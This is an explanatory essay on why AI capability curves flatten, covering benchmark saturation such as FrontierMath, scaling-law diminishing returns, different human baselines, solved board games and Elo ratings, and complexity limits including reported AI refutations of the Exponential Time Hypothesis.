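# Plateaus in AI capability: problems that more compute or better search cannot speed up, and where the limits lie relative to human ability

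## What a capability plateau is, and which human level it is compared with

An AI capability plateau is a period in which added resources bring little or no measured improvement on a task. These resources are mostly compute (the number of elementary operations used to train or run a system), data, and research effort on better algorithms. Developers have increased all three for more than a decade. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024. They credit most of the field's long-run progress to that growth, together with more data and more efficient algorithms. Whether progress will plateau, and at what level relative to human ability, matters to anyone who plans around these systems.

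The simplest reason for a flat curve is that performance has reached a ceiling, the best that any system could do on the task with the information and resources allowed. For example, no one can score higher than full marks on a spelling test.

A performance curve can also flatten well below the maximum score because adding more of one resource has stopped helping. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, described such a case in October 2025 using FrontierMath, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule) of several hundred hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. It estimated that GPT-5, an OpenAI model of that year, would solve less than 50% of the problems even with unlimited retries, according to posts mirrored by Lightnews (2025). Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that, as a check, GPT-5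 was given 100 further attempts at each of ten randomly drawn problems it had never solved, and every attempt failed. Epoch AI also estimated that all the models it had tested, taken together, would probably solve less than 70%. These limits applied to retrying with the models available that autumn. The problems did have answers, and newer models solved more of them. A single run of the later GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the three easier tiers, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

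### When the questions run out

FrontierMath's hardest tier, Tier 4, shows another way a chart can go flat. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported that the best model in July 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 6.3% and that most leading models scored zero. GPT-5 Pro later scored 13% and GPT-5.4 Pro 38%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* disclosed that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems. The corrected June release, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, repaired 12 Tier 4 problems and dropped 7, leaving 43, two of them public. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's September 2026 launch page, gives a score of 97.6% on the corrected set, which works out at 40 of the 41 private problems.

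The first and last scores in that rise are not directly comparable, because the test was corrected in between. Epoch's posts, reprinted in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, report that the corrections raised scores across the board. Even a perfect mathematician would have lost marks on the old version, because its answer key contained errors. But the corrections cannot account for much of the rise. Even if o4-mini had answered all 12 of the repaired problems correctly and received no credit for them under the old key, its corrected score would be little more than a third.

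With one private problem left unsolved, the next model could gain at most 2.4 points, however strong it was. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, an aggregator's page, already lists GPT-6.1 Sol at 100% and attributes the score to an Epoch run in late September. Scores cannot rise above 100%, so the chart will stay flat from there whether or not models get better at mathematics.

Researchers call this benchmark saturation, though the usage varies. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) count a benchmark as saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are near the highest observed. If the top scores are only close together, whatever their level, they call it stagnation, which a new kind of model may end. Their index divides the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get R, then computes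 exp(−R²). A value near 1 means the gap is small relative to its standard error. Of 60 language-model benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more.

By this definition, Tier 4 was not saturated when GPT-6 Astra came out. The five scores in OpenAI's table range from 73.2% to 97.6%, and with the default settings of Akhtar and colleagues, the formula gives about 0.18, which falls in their "low" band. The leading model answered nearly all the questions correctly, but the test could still be used to rank the models behind it. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, is more saturated, with six models in the same table scoring between 92.6% and 96.0%. Saturation in this sense doesn't depend on human scores, and models can all be above the human level on a test while still differing measurably from one another. Some plateaus come from faulty tests, such as SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair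 tasks in which many of the checks rejected working solutions.

### Diminishing returns

Even with a sound test and an endless supply of questions, a curve can look finished when it is not. A common way to describe improvement with scale is a saturating curve:

error = E + A·C^(−a)

Here C is compute, E is the error that remains no matter how much compute is used, and A·C^(−a) is the reducible error, which shrinks as compute grows. The constant A sets the size of the reducible error, and the exponent a sets how fast it shrinks. Halving it takes 2^(1/a) times as much compute. If a = 0.1, that is 2^10, or 1,024 times as much, and the next halving requires multiplying compute by 1,024 again.

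Take an invented task on which E is 5% and the reducible error starts at 40 percentage points.

| Compute, relative to the start | Reducible error (points) | Total error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 45% |
| 1,024 | 20 | 25% |
| about 1 million | 10 | 15% |
| about 1 billion | 5 | 10% |

At fourfold growth a year, each step down the table takes five years. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind report, combines cheaper hardware, larger budgets and better algorithms into a single measure, "effective compute", and estimates that it grows roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, each step would take about three years.

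At the third row of this curve, total error is 15%. Doubling the compute removes 0.7 of a point, and multiplying it by ten removes about 2.1 points. On a 400-question test, chance alone gives the difference between two such scores a standard error of about 2.5 points, so even the tenfold increase may not produce a visible improvement. The curve looks flat here, although error is still ten points above the floor. The underlying process is the same as at the first row, where a tenfold increase removed eight points and the improvement was easy to see.

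The floor is just as easy to misjudge. Between the second and third rows, the total error falls from 25% to 15% along a curve with a floor of 5%. A curve with no floor (E = 0 and a of about 0.074) passes through the same two points and stays within a quarter of a percentage point of the first curve between them. The two are therefore hard to tell apart even with a thousandfold range of data, so a fit to past scores is weak evidence about a ceiling. Better evidence has to come from what information the task supplies and how much calculation it demands.

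E is also somewhat ambiguous. Ideally, it is the irreducible error, which remains even for an ideal predictor because the available data do not determine the outcome. But each curve describes one family of systems, and if that family has a blind spot, its curve levels off at a higher error than necessary. A new method can then start a new, lower curve. Genewein and colleagues note that scaling curves have predicted improvement well over limited ranges, but that simple versions of them sometimes break down.

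### Score, cost and consequence

So far the vertical axis has been a score, but the resources needed to reach that score can keep falling after the score reaches its maximum. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports two results for one model. With a standard harness (the software that feeds the model its observations and stores its notes), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000. With a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9% for $19,000. Without the second run, 62.7% would have looked like a limit of the model. At 99.9% the score has almost no room to rise, but the cost and the number of moves can still fall.

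A system's effect on the world can change much more or much less than its measured capability. A rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.99% is less than one percentage point, but it cuts mistakes a hundredfold, which may decide whether anyone can leave the system unattended. A hospital short of beds, on the other hand, may gain little from better diagnoses. Effects can also grow while capability stays the same. Genewein and colleagues work through a case in which the compute cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls fourfold each year. A job that costs $1 billion today would then cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Existing capabilities would be used far more widely even if the best system stopped improving.

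### Four human baselines

"Human level" can mean the level of at least four things: a typical person, the best individual, a person with tools, or a large organisation. Published definitions use different comparisons. ARC Prize uses the median person it tested, and GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than that person on 96% of levels. Shah and colleagues set the threshold for "exceptional" artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Genewein and colleagues place AGI at roughly the median individual, and for superintelligence they require a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years.

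They give those experts only the technology of 2010. A cutoff is useful because better tools raise the human baseline. If people could use anything they can build, they could build the superintelligence and have it do the task, and its performance would count as human performance.

FrontierMath Tier 4 shows how much the choice of human level matters. No measured human score is at hand, so the comparison has to be based on how Epoch built the test. A typical person would score close to zero, so o4-mini, at 6.3%, was already above that level in July 2025, when the press was reasonably describing its result as a failure. The best individual is a higher standard. A problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and at the upper end several days, so a leading number theorist given enough time would have easily beaten o4-mini on her own subject. But the problems cover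 most of modern mathematics, and it is doubtful that any one person could match 97.6% across all of it.

With a computer algebra system and a library, she gets further, perhaps much further. With GPT-6 Astra as a tool, she can start from its 97.6%, so the model cannot be ahead of her unless she makes its answers worse. The organisation is the group of mathematicians who wrote the problems. Between them they should know every answer, so 97.6% is slightly below their level. In practice the group also made mistakes, and Epoch's update addressed errors in 42% of the whole benchmark. The same score is therefore far above human level, probably above it, at best equal to it, or slightly below it, depending on which human level it is compared with.

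### Where a ceiling can sit

Headroom is the distance between the best human performance on a task and the task's ceiling. The ceiling can be below human performance only if the system has less to work with than the person does. For instance, a program that reads a written summary of an X-ray may never match a radiologist who sees the image. If both have the same to work with, the ceiling can be no lower than the top of the human range, which the best people reach and ordinary people don't. The spelling test has a ceiling at this level, so its headroom is zero.

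The ceiling may also be just above the best people. Suppose the most careful reader can correctly sort 97% of a set of letters with partly illegible handwriting, and the writing is legible enough for at most 98% to be sorted correctly. A machine can then be superhuman at the job by such a small margin that hardly anyone will notice. Or the ceiling may be far above the best people, as in long arithmetic, where computers overtook people decades ago and kept improving. A flat line on a chart is compatible with all of these positions.

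In DeepMind's April 2025 safety paper, Shah and colleagues plan on the assumption that AI capabilities will not stop advancing once they match those of the most capable human at a given task. They call this assumption "no human ceiling". The baseline is the best individual, so a system could pass it and still be far less capable than a large organisation. The paper's opening summary is more guarded. There, they see no fundamental blocker that would keep systems built with current methods at human level, so they treat stronger systems as a serious possibility. Their reasons are that superhuman systems already exist and that they found no principled argument for progress stopping at parity. Neither wording specifies how far beyond parity AI would go. The assumption fails for tasks where the best human already gets a perfect score, so its importance depends on how many of the tasks people care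 about are like that.

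## Tasks with a best possible score

Some tasks have a ceiling because a perfect answer exists, and board games are the clearest examples. In a two-player game without dice or hidden cards, every position is a win, a draw or a loss for the player to move, assuming neither side makes a mistake. Perfect play means never turning a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

Ordinary adults can already play noughts and crosses as well as it can be played. The game has 5,478 possible positions, and anyone who completes lines, blocks the opponent's lines and watches for double threats will get at least a draw. A supercomputer can do no better than draw against such a person, so there is no room to improve on human play.

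### Solved games

Checkers has about 5×10^20 positions. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved in *Checkers Is Solved* that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. They calculated the result of every position with one piece on the board, then two, and so on up to ten, which gave them a database of 39 trillion positions. They also searched forwards from the opening until the lines of play reached positions in that database. This search covered only about 10^14 positions, because proving that a player can avoid losing requires finding just one good reply to each of the opponent's moves.

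The team's program cannot lose from the starting position, so checkers is "weakly solved". A strong solution would give the result of every position that can arise. In an ultra-weak solution, mathematicians know who should win but not how, as with Hex on large boards. The work also depended on the available hardware. Computing the eight-piece positions took the team seven years, from 1989 to 1996, but the same calculation took a month in 2001.

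The best human player, Marion Tinsley, was already close to this ceiling. He lost three games between 1950 and 1991. That record isn't enough evidence on its own, because his opponents were also human and may not have been good enough to exploit his mistakes. But he also narrowly beat Chinook, the team's own program, in a 1992 title match. And when the team compared the main lines of their proof with published human analysis, they found only unimportant errors in the human analysis.

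Even so, Schaeffer and colleagues report that Chinook was much stronger than every human player by 1996 and that faster processors have widened the gap since. This is possible because a program that never loses can still win more often. In a drawn position, several moves may preserve the draw, but some are much harder for a person to answer. The proof doesn't help choose between them, and it may not contain the winning reply if the opponent makes a losing mistake. Checkers programs therefore had somewhat more room to improve at beating people than at avoiding losses, where very little room remained.

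### Chess, Go and the Elo formula

Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of chess positions somewhere between 10^40 and 10^50 and expected the game to remain unsolved for a long time. Without a solution, nobody can compare a chess player with perfect play directly. The usual substitute is the Elo rating, which predicts the score between two players from the difference between their ratings:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

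R_A and R_B are the ratings of players A and B. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal ratings give an expected score of 50%, a lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

To support their "no human ceiling" assumption, Shah and colleagues compare a chess engine rated 3643 in 2024 with Magnus Carlsen, whose 2882 in 2014 is the highest rating any person has reached. The 761-point difference gives an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−761/400)), or about 98.8%. They call this a win rate, but it counts each draw as half a win, so 976 wins and 24 draws in 1,000 games would give the same figure.

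The calculation is rough, because a rating only places a player relative to others in the same pool. If everyone's rating went up by 500, all the predictions would stay the same. Carlsen earned his rating against people, while the engines earned theirs against other engines. Even engine ratings don't carry over from one list to another. CCRL (2026), a volunteer group that runs matches between chess programs, had Stockfish 17.1 at the top of its May blitz list with 3792. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives the newer Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 on one list and 3829 on another, both for variants of chess with rearranged starting positions. The formula would give Stockfish 18 expected scores of 99.9% and 99.6% against a player rated 2882, but neither is a serious forecast of a match with Carlsen.

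Still, no reasonable correction would make people equal to engines. In 2020 the Stockfish team estimated that version 11, running on an ordinary four-core processor, could play evenly with the human champion using a thousandth of his thinking time, or about seven seconds to his two hours. The estimate did not come from a match, but later versions are stronger.

Centuries of study had left the best human chess players well short of perfect play. An engine that scores 98.8% against the best human can gain at most 1.2 percentage points on that measure, so any remaining progress in chess can only be measured in games between engines.

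Go turned out much the same, with programs passing the best human players first by learning from human games and later purely by playing against themselves. It is unclear how much these programs can still improve. The training curves of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two self-taught DeepMind programs, have long tails with hardly any improvement, either because the programs were approaching perfect play or because their neural networks were too small. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, suggest that the networks may have been too small. They trained similar programs on two smaller games, Connect Four and Pentago, and worked out which network size makes the best use of a given amount of training. If the same law holds for Go, networks up to a hundred times larger would have become stronger in the same training time. They are not sure that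 it does, since Go is a much bigger game with different rules.

### Why ratings bunch together near perfect play

Most experts believe that chess, like checkers, is a draw with perfect play, although nobody has proved it. Two nearly perfect players would then draw almost every game, and their ratings would be almost equal even if one made ten times as many mistakes as the other. CCRL's blitz list fits this pattern. Engines rated around 2600 draw roughly a quarter of their games, while those at the top draw 75% to 90%.

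The Elo formula shows how strong the effect is. Suppose a player wins or draws every game against a certain opponent.

| Share of games drawn | Score of the unbeaten player | Rating lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 75% | 191 |
| 75% | 62.5% | 89 |
| 90% | 55% | 35 |
| 98% | 51% | 7 |

The stronger player in the last row might be flawless, but its rating lead would still fall within the margin of error on most rating lists.

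*Diary STC rating list* (Schröder) covers 27,000 games between a January 2026 version of Stockfish and a range of other engines. Stockfish won 8,937, drew 16,705 and lost 1,358, for a score of 64%, or a lead of about 100 rating points over the average opponent. It won 87% of the decisive games, which would correspond to a lead of about 330 points in a game without draws.

One way round this is to have the engines play each opening twice, swapping colours, and count which engine wins each pair of games. The Chessprogramming wiki's *TCEC Season 19* describes the 2020 final of a leading engine championship, in which Stockfish beat Leela Chess Zero by 54½ to 45½, a difference of only about 31 Elo. White won all 27 games that weren't drawn, so many wins cancelled out within a pair. Stockfish won ten pairs and Leela won one.

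Stockfish 18's lead over Stockfish 11 also shrinks when both have more time to think. Computer Chess Index (2026) measured a lead of 395 points when each side had about eight seconds for a whole game, but only 225 when each had about two and a half minutes. With more time, the older version finds more of the good moves by itself. We would expect the lead to shrink like this near a ceiling, though it could also just mean that extra search has diminishing returns.

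Chess engines are still improving. In their own tests, Stockfish's developers found gains of up to 50, 46, 46 and 44 points for versions 16, 17, 18 and 19, each over the previous version. Computer Chess Index found a combined gain of 66 points for the first three of these versions at its longest time setting, less than half the sum of the developers' figures.

None of these numbers gives the distance to perfect play, because no perfect player is in the pool. The high share of draws could mean that the engines make very few mistakes, or that they make the same mistakes and fail to exploit them in each other. The second explanation is plausible because the Stockfish team trains its engine on positions that a Leela network has scored. The rating lists would look about the same whether chess engines were a few points below perfect play or a few hundred.

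### Hex, where perfect play is on the chart

In the board game Hex, researchers can measure how far a program is from perfect play. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board of hexagons, and the first to connect their two sides wins. There are no draws, and the rules are the same at every board size. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) uses Hex to track playing strength as it rises to perfect play. An existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Jones set its rating to zero, so any other player's rating is its distance from perfect play.

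The experiment used the AlphaZero method, in which a neural network guides a search through possible moves and learns from games against itself. Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, varying the length of training and the size of the network, from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the models and rated them with about 700 million games, in which each played both colours equally often.

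The curve had a similar S shape for every board size. With very little compute, the agents played at random. With more, the best agents gained about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in training compute, until the curve flattened at zero. On the steep part, an agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the games. Jones points out that the same odds arise in a toy game where each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws has a two-thirds chance of winning. The match is only approximate, because the toy game would give 400 Elo per tenfold increase and has no ceiling.

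More compute brought no gain on the flat part because the best agents were already splitting their games evenly with MoHex. Jones counts a rating of −50 as almost perfect, but by the Elo formula such an agent scores 43% against MoHex. With perfect play the first player always wins, so a score of 43% means the agent makes mistakes and loses about one in seven of the games in which it moves first.

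Each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven, or about 118,000 over the six steps from 3×3 to 9×9. Reaching perfect play on the 9×9 board still took just under three hours on one consumer graphics card. If the trend continued to 19×19, the size of a Go board, perfect play would take about 280 million times as much compute as on 9×9, or nearly 100,000 years on that card. Nobody has checked this, and MoHex can't supply a perfect opponent for boards that large, but within the range Jones tested, results on the smaller boards predicted those on the larger ones well.

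Larger boards also leave more to learn. On Jones's fitted curves, random play is about 240 points below perfect play on the 3×3 board and about 1,860 below on the 9×9 board.

An agent can also spend compute on searching further ahead during a game. On the 9×9 board, ten times as much training made up for about fifteen times less search, until search could not be cut any further. Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training for the same gain, and suggests this is because search only has to improve the move in the current position, while training has to improve play in every position the agent might meet. Strength also followed an S-shaped curve as search increased, eventually levelling off.

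Jones warns that such smooth behaviour may be specific to Hex. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros found similar growth with compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but all three games are much smaller than chess.

### A proved minimum for sorting

Outside games, the best possible score can be a minimum amount of work. One example is a program that sorts a list only by comparing two items at a time. A list of n items can start in n! different orders (n! is n × (n−1) × … × 1), and the program has to distinguish all of them. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. The program therefore needs at least log2(n!) comparisons in the worst case, which is about n·log2(n) − 1.44n for long lists. Five items, for example, have 120 possible orders, but six comparisons can distinguish only 64, so some lists of five need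 at least seven comparisons.

Sorting a million items takes a minimum of about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. A naive method that compares every pair needs about 500 billion. Merge sort, a standard method that repeatedly merges short sorted lists into longer ones, never needs more than 19 million, which is fewer by a factor of about 26,000. No algorithm that sorts by comparing items can improve on merge sort's worst case by more than about 2.4%. For lists of any length, the possible gain over merge sort is at most a constant factor.

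The proof covers only methods that work by comparing items. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on what computational complexity implies for AI, mentions counting sort and radix sort as ways around it. Radix sort puts numbers into bins by one digit at a time, so a million six-digit numbers take six passes through the list and no comparisons.

The bound also limits only the number of comparisons, not the time they take. A teacher who sorts 1,000 exam papers by hand with merge sort makes at most 8,977 comparisons. No method can guarantee fewer than 8,530, so a better one could lower her maximum by at most 5%. At three seconds per comparison, though, she needs about seven and a half hours, while a computer needs less than a thousandth of a second.

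### When people are already at the ceiling

The size of a task is only a rough guide to whether people have reached its ceiling. Checkers has millions of times as many positions as Connect Four, yet its champion hardly ever lost. Forced captures help by leaving players fewer choices and clearing the board quickly. Draws help too, since a player can make a slightly inferior move and still avoid losing. In Hex, which has no draws, any mistake in a winning position gives the win to the opponent.

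A person's ability to avoid the mistakes that change the result matters more. In noughts and crosses, a few simple rules are enough to avoid them. In checkers, a person could nearly do so after a lifetime of study. In chess and Go, the right move often depends on consequences further ahead than anyone can calculate, and small advantages add up over a long game.

It is hard to tell from human results alone whether the best players are near the best possible score. Garry Kasparov was the top-ranked chess player for about twenty years and dominated his rivals much as Tinsley had dominated checkers. Tinsley was close to perfect, but Kasparov lost to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, and chess engines have kept improving since.

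## What computational hardness does and does not rule out

Sorting a million items takes only about twice as many comparisons per item as sorting a thousand. For many other problems, the number of steps grows so quickly with size that even an enormous increase in compute barely helps. Computational complexity theory is the study of this growth. It describes the number of steps a method takes as a function of n, the size of the problem, such as the number of cities on a route. It ignores constant factors, so methods that take n² and 50n² steps count as equally good.

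Suppose a computer can just manage a problem of size 100, and then its owner gets 1,000 or a million times more compute.

| Cost grows as | Largest size with 1,000 times more compute | Largest size with a million times more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| n | 100,000 | 100 million |
| n² | about 3,160 | 100,000 |
| n³ | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1.3^n | about 126 | about 153 |
| 2^n | about 110 | about 120 |

A thousandfold increase in compute lets a method that takes n² steps handle inputs about 32 times larger in the same time, because 32 is roughly the square root of 1,000. A method that takes 2^n steps can handle only about ten more elements, because each extra element doubles the work. If compute grows fourfold a year, as it has in the largest training runs, the 2^n method gains two elements a year.

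A better method can increase the size of problem a computer can solve far more than faster hardware can. Replacing the 2^n method with a 1.3^n method would let the original computer handle about 264 elements instead of 100. Handling 264 elements with the old method would take 2^164 times as much compute.

### P, NP, NP-hard and undecidable problems

P is the class of problems that some method solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n. Sorting is an example.

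NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. *The wonderful world of SAT solvers* (The Polytechnic, 2021), a student newspaper introduction, uses the formula (A or B) and (not A or B), which is true exactly when B is true. Exam timetabling and circuit design checks can both be written as SAT problems. In 3-SAT, each bracketed clause has at most three entries, each a variable or its negation. A formula with 100 variables has more than 10^30 possible assignments, but checking one takes a single pass through the formula.

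A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. 3-SAT is NP-hard, and so is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Being NP-hard doesn't by itself mean that a problem takes exponential time, because nobody has proved that P and NP are different.

An undecidable problem is one that no program can solve in every case, however long it runs. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop.

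### What mathematicians have proved

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can solve problems like the halting problem, which is to tell whether a program stops on a given input. Suppose a program H could always do this. Someone could then write a program D that takes any program and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text. D loops forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, it therefore stops exactly when H outputs that it won't. H is wrong about D, so H cannot exist.

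The proof that the halting problem is undecidable rules out only a program that can correctly tell whether any given program will eventually stop. Software tools can still find endless loops in many ordinary programs. People have no known way around the limit either. A few lines of code can search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and after almost three centuries of work on the underlying question, mathematicians still don't know whether that search would ever end.

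The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, applies to solvable problems and shows that computers can solve more of them when given enough extra time. For example, some problems can be solved in n³ steps but not in n², and some can be solved in exponential time but not in polynomial time. Generalised chess, played on an n×n board with more pieces as the board grows, is an example of the second kind. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that working out who wins from an arbitrary position takes exponential time if there is no fifty-move draw rule.

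No future discovery can overturn the hardness result for chess on an n×n board, but that result describes how the computing time for perfect play grows with the size of the board. It sets no minimum time for the ordinary 8×8 game, which has a fixed number of positions. It also doesn't limit how well a program can play without being perfect, and chess engines are far better than the best people.

Much less has been proved about NP. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) reviews what is known about machines that can guess an answer and then check it. Researchers proved in 1983 that such machines can do more in linear time than ordinary ones, and have since extended the result only to slightly longer running times. Most complexity theorists believe that P ≠ NP, but the blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* predicts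 that neither people nor machines will prove it in its author's lifetime. One obstacle is that a proof has to rule out every polynomial-time method, including methods that look nothing like a search for the answer.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its reported refutation

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. As *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) states it, there is a constant c > 0 such that no deterministic method solves every 3-SAT formula with n variables in 2^(cn) steps, even allowing an extra factor polynomial in the formula's length.

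ETH implies that researchers can't find 3-SAT methods that take 2^(cn) steps with c as close to zero as they like. This is weaker than the claim that you have to try nearly every combination, which is how The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* describes ETH. Researchers already had methods that took about 1.3^n steps, or 2^(0.38n).

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved ETH. A few hours later its rival Anthropic announced a nearly identical proof, and GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that both companies' models had reached their proofs on 16 October. The primary documents are OpenAI's preprint *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false* and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) time algorithm for 3-SAT*. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026),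 in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both methods as

2^O(n · log log n / √log n)

where the O stands for an unstated constant factor. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every positive c. If the proofs are right, ETH is false.

Both companies say they verified their proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small core of Lean's code checks each step against basic logical axioms. Programmers have written that core in several languages because a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports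 that OpenAI's Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than its paper, but that this bound still refutes ETH.

Human checking was at an earlier stage. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT agreed to lead an outside group examining OpenAI's proof, but they warned that their participation does not certify it, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. GeekWeek reported that nobody had yet gone through all the material. TechRadar's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't slow science paper blitz* described OpenAI's work as neither peer reviewed nor independently verified.

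Specialists started building on the result within weeks. Brunner and colleagues, who publish as the MIT Hardness Group, treat ETH as false, and Strassle and Subercaseaux call it "recently refuted". *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) more cautiously describes the two preprints as claiming to refute ETH, and Genewein and colleagues call them "candidate refutations" in the November 2026 copy of their report. ETH is very probably false, because there are two machine-checked proofs against it and several experts already rely on them, but none of these accounts reports a completed outside review.

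*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026), a single-author preprint written with Anthropic's Claude models, explains how Anthropic's algorithm works. The algorithm turns the formula into a network of K nodes, with a string of bits on every link and a table of numbers at every node. To count the satisfying assignments, it adds up the products of table entries over all possible settings of the strings. To avoid going through every setting, it rewrites the condition that linked nodes agree on their shared string as a sum of positive and negative terms, each of which can be calculated quickly in its own order. It then merges groups of nodes and repeats the process on the merged network. Each extra level of this recursion squares the number of nodes, which doubles log K, and divides the exponent by about √2. The exponent therefore shrinks in proportion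 to 1/√log K, which produces the square root in the running time.

The method is useless in practice. Majdoddin estimates that the bound Anthropic proved for general 3-SAT overtakes the best earlier methods only at around 2^(2.2×10^12) variables, and that an improved version would do so at around 2^(8.6×10^9). Even for easier formulas, with as many clauses as variables, the improved version would need about 2^420 clauses, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. OpenAI's method needs even larger formulas to overtake the earlier methods.

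### Why a false ETH would not make P equal NP

A refutation of ETH leaves the new running time very far from polynomial. The table shows the number of steps for a million variables, with every hidden constant set to one. Its third row uses Strassle and Subercaseaux's slightly better bound for formulas whose number of clauses is proportional to n.

| Running time | Steps for a million variables |
| --- | --- |
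| n³ | about 2^60 |
| 2^√n | 2^1,000 |
| 2^(n/√log n) | about 2^224,000 |
| 2^n | 2^1,000,000 |

P = NP would require a method like the one in the top row, though the fixed power could be different. Even on the third row's generous assumptions, 1,000 times more compute would add only about 46 variables to the million. With the real constants, the new methods would bring no benefit at this size.

Brunner and colleagues propose replacing ETH with an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. They prove it equivalent to the claim that no method solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0. The new methods don't contradict this, because their exponent, n/√log n, eventually exceeds n^0.99, or n to any other power below one. Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, many of the hardness results that assumed ETH still hold with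 slightly smaller exponents. If this hypothesis also turned out to be false, researchers could still use several weaker conjectures, all of which would have to be false for P to equal NP.

The speed-up extends well beyond 3-SAT. Strassle and Subercaseaux show that if a machine can guess and check an answer in t steps, an ordinary computer can determine whether an answer exists in 2^O(t/√log t) steps. The method must use the internal workings of the check, since they also note that no such general speed-up exists when the machine can consult a random black box. For some problems the new methods may not help at all. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* gives the example of problems whose solution must be a connected network. A natural formula for that condition uses about n·log n variables, so the new bound has an exponent of at least n·√log n, which is worse than n.

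### What a worst-case result leaves open

The apparent fall of ETH made no problem easier in practice. Engineers solve large NP-hard problems every day, although the theory gives them no fast general method. They can do this because NP-hardness describes how the computation needed for the hardest instances grows with their size. *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists several ways around a hardness result, starting with the possibility that the conjecture behind it is false.

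The instances people care about may be much easier than the worst ones. According to MIT lecture notes, programs often solve SAT very efficiently in practice, though some real instances still take them exponential time. One reason they are often fast is a shortcut called unit propagation. If a formula contains the clause (not A or B) and the program sets A to true, then B must be true too. That may leave only one option in another clause, and so on, so a single guess can settle hundreds of variables. *Complexity no Bar to AI* mentions that SAT solvers handle planning problems with millions of variables and clauses.

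Randomness helps when a small chance of error or delay is acceptable. A non-prime passes one round of a standard random test for prime numbers at most a quarter of the time, so its chance of passing 20 independent rounds is below one in a trillion. But most complexity theorists doubt that randomness alone would make NP-hard problems easy.

A specialised method can use facts that a general method can't. For example, a round trip that visits every node of a network once is easier to find if the network can be drawn on paper without crossing lines. For a network of n nodes, the exponent in the worst-case running time is then about √n instead of n. With 10,000 nodes, it falls from 10,000 to 100, ignoring constants.

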